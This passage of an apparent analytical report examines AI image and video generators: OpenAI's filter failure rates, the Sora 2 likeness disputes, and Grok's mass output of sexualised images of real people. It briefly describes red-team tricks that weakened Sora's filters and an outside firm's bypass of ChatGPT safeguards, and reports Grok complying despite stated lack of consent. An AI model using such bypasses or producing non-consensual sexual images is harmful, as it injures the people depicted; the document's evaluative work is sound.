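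OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request first. The model often turned a forbidden request into a safe picture, so only 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules. But the filters missed 58 of those 464, or 12.5%. The remaining violations were probably harder to recognise because the model had already dealt with the more obvious requests.

How safe either mode appears depends on the denominator. OpenAI's summary figure is the share of all images from adversarial prompts, including the harmless ones, that were safe: 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The denominator for Sora 2 includes only violating videos. The table shows how much the choice of denominator changes the results.

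| Test | What the percentage is a share of | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, nudity and suggestive content | Violating samples | 2.4% |
| Sora 2, sexual content using a likeness | Violating videos | 1.6% |
| Images 2.0, all categories | Violating images | 3.9% |
| Images 2.0, all categories | All images from adversarial prompts | 0.9% |
| Images 2.0 in thinking mode, all categories | Violating images | 12.5% |
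| Images 2.0 in thinking mode, all categories | All images from adversarial prompts | 0.8% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, all categories | All adversarial prompts | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare, all categories | All adversarial prompts | 1.41% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which covers a more precise model, Sunburst, and a faster one, Flare. OpenAI also retested Images 2.0 for comparison, and 1.64% of prompts led to a violating image that a user would have seen, up from 0.9% in April. The prompts, grading or filters must have differed between the two tests, so a small change from one card to the next is weak evidence about safety. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models in how many violating images got through.

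For sexual content, 0.52% of test prompts got a violating image past Sunburst's safeguards. OpenAI warns that these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, but people make so many requests that even a low rate could matter. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that users create 4 billion images a week. If one in 100,000 came from a sexual prompt as difficult as those in the test, those 40,000 prompts would produce about 208 violating images a week. At one in a million, there would be about 21. These shares are hypothetical because OpenAI doesn't report in its cards how often people try such prompts. Without that number, nobody outside the company can use the test score to estimate harm.

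The September card comes closest to measuring the nurse's problem. OpenAI tested for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", but grouped them under "Other" with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to disable the safeguards. It reported only the failure rate for the whole category, 1.64% for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare, so outsiders can't tell what the rate was for real people. OpenAI also left out how often harmless requests were wrongly blocked, which it had reported for Sora 2.

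Both image cards have a section on the Preparedness Framework, unlike the Sora 2 card. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as a new safety challenge in each card, but its tests under the framework were for other dangers. In April, it asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins. A weapons expert found a few accurate enough to be useful, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it requires for a model with High capability in biology. In September, it had the models write answers to biology and hacking questions inside images. Neither model reached the High threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

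These tests confirm that OpenAI can apply its framework to an image generator, even though the framework has no threshold for deepfakes.

Google DeepMind describes automated and human evaluations of Gemini Omni Flash on its *Creating your prompts* page. Google's figures would be hard to compare with OpenAI's unless both companies used the same prompts and definition of a violation.

### Tests by outsiders

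OpenAI ran or commissioned all the tests in its cards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* similarly notes that the company's March 2026 post described Sora's protections without external evaluation data.

Outside testers have found failures that OpenAI's averages don't show. In June 2026, two months after OpenAI reported 99.1% safe output for Images 2.0, the security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent images, as Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports. OpenAI said it had acted to stop this after the BBC contacted it. The attack doesn't refute the 99.1%, which is an average over a fixed set of prompts. But the average can be high even if one method of attack works reliably, and people who want to abuse the product can share that method.

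Leng and colleagues made a broader comparison of models but did not test commercial safeguards. They switched off external filters and gave the same seven downloadable models 1,184 prompts designed to produce unsafe content, generating ten images per prompt from each model. They then used a classifier to assess all 82,880 images. On one set of detailed prompts, it classified 20% and 28% of the two diffusion models' images as unsafe, compared with 30% to 61% for the five newer systems.

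The diffusion models appeared safer because they often processed complicated prompts incorrectly and produced garbled images, which the classifier counted as safe. In a follow-up test with 50 complicated prompts, they garbled 66% and 80% of the images, while none of the newer systems garbled more than 4.5%.

Commercial products have moved in the same direction. OpenAI (2025) wrote that ChatGPT's new image generator was part of the chat model itself, unlike the earlier diffusion model, and that this created new risks. Older generators seemed safe partly because they failed to understand what users wanted. As models get better at following instructions, filters have to stop requests that an older model would have failed to carry out.

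## How did OpenAI justify its image and video releases, and what did critics answer?

OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing tools that can depict real people. It wanted users to have as much creative freedom as possible, and it argued that a company can learn some things about misuse only from real use. It calls the second idea iterative deployment, or releasing a product with limits and adjusting them afterwards. Critics answered that the people in the pictures had never agreed to be part of the trial. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in April 2026, but for business reasons, and has kept releasing more capable image generators.

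The limits on depicting real people loosened, tightened and loosened again:

| Release or rule | Famous people named in a prompt | Photographs of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | OpenAI removed their names from prompts | Only a small group of users could upload them |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Adults allowed unless they opted out | Users could edit photographs of adults but not of children |
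| Sora 2, September 2025 | Blocked, though many dead celebrities were not | Blocked. People could register their own likeness instead |
| Sora rules, March 2026 | Blocked unless they had registered | Allowed if the user attested to consent |

### Ten months from announcement to release

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and released it on 9 December. In between, more than 300 people in over 60 countries, mostly artists and film-makers, sent it over 500,000 requests, and outside testers tried to break its safeguards. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that October that the release was delayed because the company still needed to address safety, improve the model and find enough computing power.

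OpenAI reported that, before it added further safeguards, testers could weaken the filters for sexual content by setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world. Testers also fed their most worrying result back into Sora as a starting point and got prohibited content that no single prompt would have produced.

The main restriction at launch was on faces. Artists told OpenAI that animating a photograph of a real person was a powerful creative tool, but the company thought the feature had obvious potential for abuse. OpenAI gave it to only some users, barred images of minors and promised close monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora video generation AI model arrives globally later today* reported that the limits would last until OpenAI had refined its safeguards against deepfakes.

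This pilot was the most cautious form of iterative deployment, with few users and a specific question to answer. It would be the best evidence for the approach if OpenAI had published what it learned, but neither the Sora 2 system card nor the March 2026 rules report any findings.

In November 2024, some of the artists with early access to Sora briefly opened it to anyone and complained in an open letter that OpenAI was using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. That was a fair answer to the artists, but it doesn't apply to people whose faces other users put into videos.

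### ChatGPT begins to depict public figures

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator that could depict adult public figures from a text prompt, unless they opted out. The company had tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from producing any image of a public figure. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it said the change could help with educational, historical, satirical and political speech. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, as well as sexual, hateful and some violent images of anyone.

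Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a fuller defence in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that they are bad at predicting what people will use a tool for. She added that companies notice the harm a release might do more readily than the jokes, ideas and small pleasures lost by holding it back. On public figures, she said OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves whether to allow it.

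Jang was right that refusals have drawbacks. A cartoonist who wants to mock a president has a good claim to draw his face, and a filter that blocks every politician would stop her. But Jang's argument supports allowing satire more clearly than it supports an opt-out. Under an opt-out, OpenAI still chooses the default, and it chose to treat silence as permission. A politician's staff might hear about the opt-out list, but a local councillor or minor actor may never learn of it. Opting out by name also does little for private people, since users can upload their photographs.

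OpenAI was more careful with artistic style than with faces. In the same release, it refused requests for images in the style of a living artist, calling this a conservative approach, but it protected an artist's face only if the artist asked.

Critics focused on the opt-out and on how easy it had become to make fakes. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison called the new rule much more permissive than the old one. UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, noted that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could. BGR, a technology news site, recalled that Scarlett Johansson objected to a deepfake that used her likeness to attack Kanye West, even though she agreed with its message against antisemitism. That example is awkward for OpenAI's case because the fake was political speech but still attributed an opinion to someone who had not expressed it in that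 way.

OpenAI also launched the image generator three weeks before it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said in a footnote that the generator needed no preparedness tests beyond those it had done for GPT-4o. Those tests had covered only text and voice, so ChatGPT began to produce photorealistic images of public figures without a new persuasion test.

A few months later, OpenAI's written rules were stricter than what ChatGPT could enforce. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, told users not to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent, which ChatGPT had no way of checking. Read literally, the rule also let users generate an image of a senator from a name without the senator's consent, but required consent to retouch a photograph of the same senator.

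### Sora 2 and the consent feature

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 alongside Sora, a social app for watching, sharing and remixing users' clips. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented the model as a step towards AI that understands the physical world, and the app as a way to have fun in the meantime. For months, OpenAI staff had been using a feature that let them put themselves into videos. The whole company got the app a week before the public did, and OpenAI cited new friendships among colleagues as a sign that the feature worked.

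Sora's rules were much stricter than ChatGPT's. Sora blocked public figures and uploaded photographs of people, so a living person was supposed to appear only by registering through the consent feature, cameo. Registration required a short video with sound, which confirmed the user's identity. OpenAI renamed the feature "characters" after a legal challenge from the company Cameo, according to iAfrica.

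OpenAI required living people to opt in to video but let public figures opt out of still images. In its launch-day safety post, it said it had tightened its policies for video because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. That is reasonable for a live impersonation or a false confession, but less convincing for sexual or humiliating pictures, which can cause harm as stills.

OpenAI gave two different reasons for releasing the app by invitation. In the system card, it listed limited invitations and upload restrictions as part of its iterative deployment. In the launch post, it said invitations would make sure people joined with their friends. These aims conflict because a safety trial should grow slowly, while a social network needs people to bring others in quickly.

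Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced in early October that the app had passed a million downloads in less than five days, although it was available only in North America and by invitation. iAfrica reports that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November. OpenAI had given the first Sora to about 300 outside users for nine months before releasing it. With Sora 2's invitation-only rollout, it had only a few days to notice a problem before a very large number of people could exploit it.

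### What users made

Some early videos showed the consent feature working as OpenAI intended. Sam Altman, the chief executive, let anyone use his likeness, and a widely shared clip showed him stealing computer chips from a shop, a joke unlikely to do him much harm.

Other people found that they had agreed to more than they realised. OpenAI's original feature dealt mainly with who could use a person's likeness, not with what they could do with it. A Business Insider reporter who had opened hers to everyone found strangers using it in fetish videos. The clips contained no nudity, so a filter for explicit content had little to catch. By March 2026, OpenAI offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

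The first big dispute was over depictions of dead people. OpenAI allowed users to depict what it called historical figures, and videos of them soon filled the feed. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Press reports described a clip of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

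On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in showing historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness. The company also let representatives of other dead people ask for the same treatment.

This changed the policy less than the statement suggested. Sora still allowed a dead person's likeness until somebody objected, although a dead person can't register for the consent feature or report a video. Requiring permission for every dead person would be excessive, because nobody could give it for Julius Caesar, and a history teacher might have a good reason to show him. OpenAI could have required permission for people who had died within, say, the last 70 years, which would have covered King and Williams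 but still let users show most historical figures without permission.

The second dispute concerned a living man, *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston. In its first weeks, Sora produced videos with his likeness and voice, though he had not opted in. Romano Law's *OpenAI Strengthens Sora 2 Guardrails After Actor Bryan Cranston Raises Alarm* recounts that he complained through his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and leading talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret, said its policy had required opt-in from the start, and reported that it had strengthened the safeguards. It also repeated its support for the NO FAKES bill.

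OpenAI's policy allowed Sora to depict King, so the remedy was to change the policy. The policy already prohibited the depictions of Cranston, but the safeguards failed to enforce it. OpenAI did not publish how many other performers were depicted despite the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether Cranston's case was rare or whether it happened to others who weren't famous enough to get a joint statement.

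### The call to withdraw Sora

Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, went further in November 2025 and demanded that OpenAI take Sora 2 off the market. Its letter to Altman accused the company of repeatedly rushing out products without the necessary safeguards, and warned of dangers to democracy and to people's control of their own likeness. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, told reporters that OpenAI was willing to release something and apologise later, although it could have prevented many of the problems through different design choices before release.

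Branch's point is strong for the dead public figures, since someone at OpenAI had to decide to allow them, but weaker for Cranston, whose appearance was an error. The broader warning about democracy is harder to assess, because in the experiments, political deepfakes deceived people only about as well as fake text or audio did.

OpenAI kept adding restrictions to Sora while making the app available to more people, rather than withdrawing it in response. This was consistent with its strategy of iterative deployment.

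### Photographs of friends and relatives

By March 2026, OpenAI was confident enough to relax the limit on faces it had set in 2024. Rules it published on 23 March let users upload photographs of other people and animate them after attesting that those people had consented. The company gave "more creative expression and connection" as its reason and mentioned photographs of family and friends.

The consent feature had prevented harmless uses such as animating an old wedding photograph for a grandfather. He may be delighted to see it move, but he is unlikely to download an app and record himself for it.

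But the change also replaced a check with an attestation from the user, who had a motive to lie. The stricter filters on these videos could block a sexual clip but not an innocent-looking one made without consent, such as a stranger's animation of a dead child's photograph. OpenAI published no evidence from the 2024 pilot, or from six months of Sora 2, that users' attestations could be trusted.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

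On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing those rules, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April. Other companies could still build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI planned to end that access on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT.

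OpenAI's stated reason for shutting down Sora was a shortage of computing power. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing, and said the research team would keep working on world simulation for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described such products as unprofitable and the obvious ones to cut before a possible stock-market listing. The newsletter item *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, also says OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work.

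None of these accounts gives deepfakes as the reason for the closure. AP (2026) noted that Sora had alarmed Hollywood. The complaints may have made the app less attractive to keep, but there is no public evidence that they were decisive, and the app might well still be running if computing power had been cheaper. It would therefore be wrong to count the closure as a success for Public Citizen or as an admission by OpenAI that Sora was unsafe.

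### Image generators after Sora

OpenAI continued to produce realistic images of people after closing its video app. It had already released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, which was better at keeping a face the same across edits. *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* pointed out that this is useful for both honest photo editing and forgery. The filters usually blocked sexual and violent pictures, but users could still break OpenAI's terms by making embarrassing images of people without their consent.

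OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, five days before the Sora app closed, and Images 2.5 on 8 September. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI advertised that people in reference photographs would "look more recognizable" in new settings. It warned in the model's system card that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. Both statements describe the same improvement, so a developer can't remove this risk without making the product worse at something customers want.

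OpenAI publicly justified Images 2.5 mostly by its quality, speed and control. The announcement has only a short section on safety. Neither the announcement nor the card says whether public figures can still opt out. According to Mediasat, a later model, Images 2.6, can make animated GIFs, so OpenAI has returned to moving images to a limited extent.

### What did release teach that testing could not?

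There is a sound statistical argument for iterative deployment. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a million requests. The artists who tried the first Sora made about 500,000 requests, so if those were typical, there was a 61% chance that none of the artists would see the failure. By September 2026, users were creating more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that volume, the same failure would occur about 3,000 times a week, and somebody would soon report it.

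The calculation also shows the harm in relying on release to find rare failures, which come to light because they happen to people. Testers who search for weaknesses can do better than chance, as they did with the hospital scenes, without harming anyone outside the test.

Some of the problems behind the Sora 2 disputes were easier to find before a public release than others. OpenAI could have found the problem with dead celebrities by typing in a few names and asking an estate about the results. Cranston's case was harder to predict, but the company could have tested a long list of well-known performers before launch. The fetish videos are a better example of a problem that real use reveals, because they depended on what strangers would do with a likeness that someone had willingly shared. Even so, a closed trial with a few thousand volunteers might have exposed it.

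Release is also a good way to discover benefits. Jang's point about unexpected uses stands, because testers hired to break a product spend little time finding out whether a teacher or a comedian will value it. OpenAI says it has studied how harms arise in actual use and has changed its evaluations to focus more on real harm than on matching categories of content. Iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of learning, but the company hasn't published the findings, so outsiders can't check whether the lessons justified the harm.

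People may never learn that someone has animated their photograph, so few complaints after release would be poor evidence that users had the consent they claimed.

### Who bore the cost?

OpenAI bore some of the burden itself. It paid for computing power and moderators, received bad publicity, and had to wind down a $1 billion deal with Disney when it closed Sora. But it could end its involvement whenever it chose, unlike the people in the videos, many of whom had never used the app.

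How quickly people got help seems to have depended on who they were. King's estate obtained a change within 16 days of the launch and Cranston within 20, but both had professional representatives and attracted wide press coverage. The nurse with the false confession video would have had only the report button. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and OpenAI published no figures on how it handled ordinary complaints, but a company that relies on public outrage to find problems will tend to find those affecting famous people first.

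Changing the rules later also helps future victims more than the first ones. Iterative deployment suits mistakes a company can reverse, such as an overly strict filter that annoys users, much better than it suits intimate or defamatory fakes, because changing the rules doesn't remove existing copies.

When OpenAI shut down Sora, campaigners complained that people still had no remedy for harms that continue to spread (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). OpenAI says it will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. That will remove unpublished drafts, which is good for the people in them. It may also make it harder to trace a clip back to Sora or to the account that made it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it will keep the records that its internal search tool needs.

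## What did the sexualised images made with Grok show about xAI's safeguards?

The episode showed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had rules against the worst images its chatbot Grok produced, but its safeguards did not reliably enforce them. The rules were vaguer about pictures of real adults in underwear or swimwear. Neither xAI's framework nor its usage policy required the company to test for such images before releasing a tool that could make them. British and EU regulators opened investigations in January 2026, and neither had reached a decision by early December.

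### The "spicy" setting

Grok is available as a standalone app and inside X, the social network that xAI (now SpaceXAI) bought in March 2025. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and turns them into short videos. Users could choose a "spicy" setting for suggestive or partly nude results.

Within days, a reporter for The Verge found that the setting produced topless video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America then urged the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate. Ding and colleagues note that other advocates warned that "spicy" modes would predictably lead to more non-consensual intimate imagery.

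Erotic images of invented adults are legal in many countries, and a company can offer them without harming any particular person. Musk later said that Grok was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, but not of real ones. In The Verge's test, Grok failed to apply that distinction even to one of the most recognisable people in the world. xAI therefore had public evidence of this weakness more than four months before the much larger wave of images on X.

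### Edits under other people's posts

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the platform with Grok. Users could also ask the Grok account for an edit in a reply, and it posted the result in the same public thread. Many users asked for sexualised versions of photographs of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of the pictures were of children, and that Grok's edits showed them undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically harmed.

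A nudifier app gives the image to the user, who then decides whether to share it. Grok's public replies removed that step because the account itself posted the image, often under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers could see it. X did not require the person in the photograph to have registered, as Sora then did, or even ask the user to confirm that the person had consented.

### How many images did Grok make?

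Researchers and journalists published several estimates of the sexualised images made with Grok in January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes one by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European research group. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted images over a single day. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated totals for periods of more than a week.

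| Source | Period | Material examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, and images it had generated | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by the Grok account | Sexually suggestive or "nudified" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| New York Times | Nine days, to 8 January | About 4.4 million images posted by Grok | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
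| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million |

The estimates are closer than they look when converted to daily rates. Oh's hourly figure is equivalent to about 161,000 images a day, the New York Times' total to 200,000 and CCDH's to about 273,000. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. With a random sample of 20,000, sampling error could change CCDH's total by only about 1%, so what it counted as sexualised matters far more.

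These figures don't show how many people were victims, because one person could appear in many images. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or users' requests, so it could not tell how many images were edits made without consent. Some may have shown invented people or users who wanted a picture of themselves. The totals cover only what the Grok account posted publicly, so they exclude anything people made privately in the standalone app.

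CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It scaled this number up from 101 such images in its sample, and sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle describes the estimate as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the total could be lower, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even 19,000 is more than twice the 8,029 AI-made images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation identified in all of 2025, although the foundation counts only material that meets a legal test.

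AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This percentage can't be converted into a number of children, because it includes 18-year-olds and Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Bouchaud also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians, and took this as a sign that Grok had no apparent guardrails against propaganda. The count shows that Grok would depict politicians, but not how many of the images could have deceived anyone, because a caricature would also count as a depiction.

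### What xAI said and changed

X's first official response held users responsible. Its Safety account wrote at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of this statement. X also said it removed illegal content, suspended offending accounts and cooperated with the authorities, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor.

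Some news reports also quoted apologies that Grok had generated. These are not evidence of xAI's position, because a chatbot will write an apology or a defiant denial depending on what the user asks for.

Around 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, but people could still use the standalone app without paying. A payment record makes a user easier to trace, which may deter some abuse, but subscribers could keep making the images. The British prime minister's office objected that the change turned unlawful images into a premium service. At CCDH's average rate, Grok would have posted about a million more sexualised images between X's first statement and this restriction.

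X announced stronger measures on 14 January. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in such clothing in places where such images were illegal. This second rule depended on where the user was, so someone in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in London.

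The same month, after discussions with Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, xAI blocked people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Ofcom.

Reuters tested the new limits twice in January. Nine reporters used clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 (67%) towards the end, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance. Competing chatbots refused the same kinds of request. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting fewer such images, so X's changes had reduced the most visible abuse without stopping Grok from making the images in private.

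SpaceXAI later added restrictions for Britain, which Ofcom described in October 2026. People with British internet addresses could no longer view, generate or share pornography made with standalone Grok's image tools, and the company's "companion" chatbots could no longer hold sexually explicit conversations with British users. These measures mainly protect children from seeing pornography. They could also prevent some sexual deepfakes, but only those made in Britain. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported the changes and repeated Reuters' earlier findings, but gave no newer test of whether Grok still sexualised real people.

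### The British investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain what it had done to protect users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include preventing people from seeing intimate images shared without consent, removing illegal content quickly, and carrying out a new risk assessment before making any significant change to the service. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

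xAI was harder for Ofcom to reach. The company answered the regulator's questions on 9 January, and Ofcom then asked for urgent clarification while it considered whether to investigate xAI as well. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. British online safety law has gaps in how it covers chatbots, so Ofcom could investigate what people saw on X but not how users created illegal images in standalone Grok.

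Ofcom also planned an audit for February and March in which its staff would use test accounts on X and Grok. Its October statement gives no results from that audit, but reports that some pornography on X had remained accessible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. X fixed this, and Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom said the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

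Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), still listed the investigation as open in early December. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which it must do before a final one.

### The European Commission and other authorities

In early January, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It said those risks "seem to have materialised", according to Mann's *EC probes Grok, X* (2026).

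According to ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues*, the European Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X submitted a special risk assessment before it introduced Grok features that could significantly change the platform's risks. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" after taking its own controls into account. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X could dispute that interpretation, and the Commission had not yet ruled on it when she wrote in December 2026.

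X was fined €120 million under the Act in December 2025, but for an earlier case about transparency. Vergnolle fears that pressure from the US government could weaken enforcement. She also questions whether the EU needs its new ban on nudification tools when it could enforce the law it already has. The ban took effect in the same week as her article. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

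The British and Irish data protection regulators also began investigations in February, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office as part of a criminal inquiry that covered sexual deepfakes. Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Arizona's attorney general also began an investigation, and a group of 35 attorneys general wrote to the company that month to demand stronger protections.

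Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after xAI gave assurances about its safeguards. The blocks put immediate pressure on xAI, but they cut off people who used Grok for ordinary purposes. They also could not stop users elsewhere from making images of Indonesians or Malaysians.

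People shown in the images have sued as well. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January over sexualised images of her, some based on a photograph taken when she was a minor. Vergnolle cites lawsuits that also allege xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The second allegation, if true, would be much more serious because it concerns what xAI put into the model, not only which requests it failed to block. Neither allegation is evidence until the plaintiffs support it in court.

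### A gap in policy or a failure to apply one?

xAI's frontier safety framework would not have delayed either release, because it covers no risk close to sexual images of real people. It did not require a response once the images appeared either. xAI could have followed its framework perfectly throughout the episode.

xAI's usage policy covered some kinds of image but not others. It prohibited users from depicting real people "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising or exploiting children. X also had rules against sharing intimate images without consent, including digitally altered ones.

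| What happened | Rule in force at the time | Gap or failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok sexualised a child | xAI's usage policy and X's rules prohibited it | Failure to apply the rules |
| Grok made a nude or pornographic image of a real adult | xAI's usage policy and X's rules prohibited it | Failure to apply the rules |
| Grok put a real adult in a bikini without consent | xAI prohibited only "pornographic" depictions | Mostly a gap, which X and xAI addressed in January |
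| The company released the editing button | Neither the framework nor the usage policy required a test for sexual misuse | Gap |

The bikini images are the hardest to classify. A picture of a woman in swimwear is not usually pornographic, and she may have posted one herself. It becomes degrading when a stranger makes it from a photograph of her at work and posts it beneath her own message. A rule based on nudity would miss this, but one based on consent, such as the rule in OpenAI's usage policy, would cover it. CCDH counted images of swimwear and underwear, so an unknown but possibly large share of its three million images could be of this kind, and it would be wrong to treat all three million as violations of xAI's policy.

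The usage policy binds only users, so it also did not require xAI to do anything before release. But users could not have produced these images on X without Grok, and xAI controlled what Grok would refuse. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, it helps explain why xAI could not enforce its rules, though it doesn't prove that a larger team would have stopped the release.

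xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. If the code applied to the models behind Grok's image tools, xAI should at least have considered whether such images were a systemic risk, though it could have decided that they weren't.

British and EU platform laws require large platforms to assess a significant new feature before launching it, a step missing from xAI's framework. But X's risk reports left out Grok, and Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate Grok's developer. Although one corporate group owned both the chatbot and the network, neither the rules for chatbots nor those for networks fully covered the combined product.

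### How good was xAI's defence?

Musk argued that Grok makes images only when users ask, that it is supposed to refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixes the fault when someone manipulates it into complying. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. This doesn't directly contradict CCDH's estimate, which also includes sexualised images without nudity.

He had a point about responsibility. The people who asked for these pictures chose to humiliate someone, and in some countries they committed a crime. Users could also make such pictures with other general-purpose products. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation which found that users had got ChatGPT and Gemini to alter ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Nudifier apps were available too, so someone determined to make such an image of a particular woman could probably have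 done it without Grok.

Grok produced hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day, too many to be explained by users occasionally manipulating a working safeguard. When Reuters' reporters told Grok that the subjects objected, it still produced most of the images they asked for. The availability of other tools is a weaker defence for Grok than for a standalone app, because Grok published the images beneath the victim's own post and those tools did not.

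xAI did eventually go further than British regulators could force it to. It restricted images of real people in standalone Grok even though Ofcom had no power to investigate how users created them there. The company also reduced the public flood within about three weeks of releasing the editing button. That speed counts in its favour once the crisis had begun, but it also suggests that xAI could have introduced at least some of the same restrictions before the release, when The Verge's report had already shown it where to look.

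## How did Google, Meta, ByteDance and open-weight developers handle release?

Google, Meta and ByteDance run their main image and video generators on their own servers, so they can tighten the rules after a release. All three have done so under pressure. Open-weight developers cannot do the same, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. The table compares the four approaches.

| | What they released | Depictions of real people | Published assessment | Change after criticism |
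|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Omni (video) and Nano Banana (images), as online services | Allowed within a policy against sexual and misleading uses. Changing people's speech in videos restricted at launch | Model cards that describe content-safety tests | Paused images of people in 2024, then brought them back with limits |
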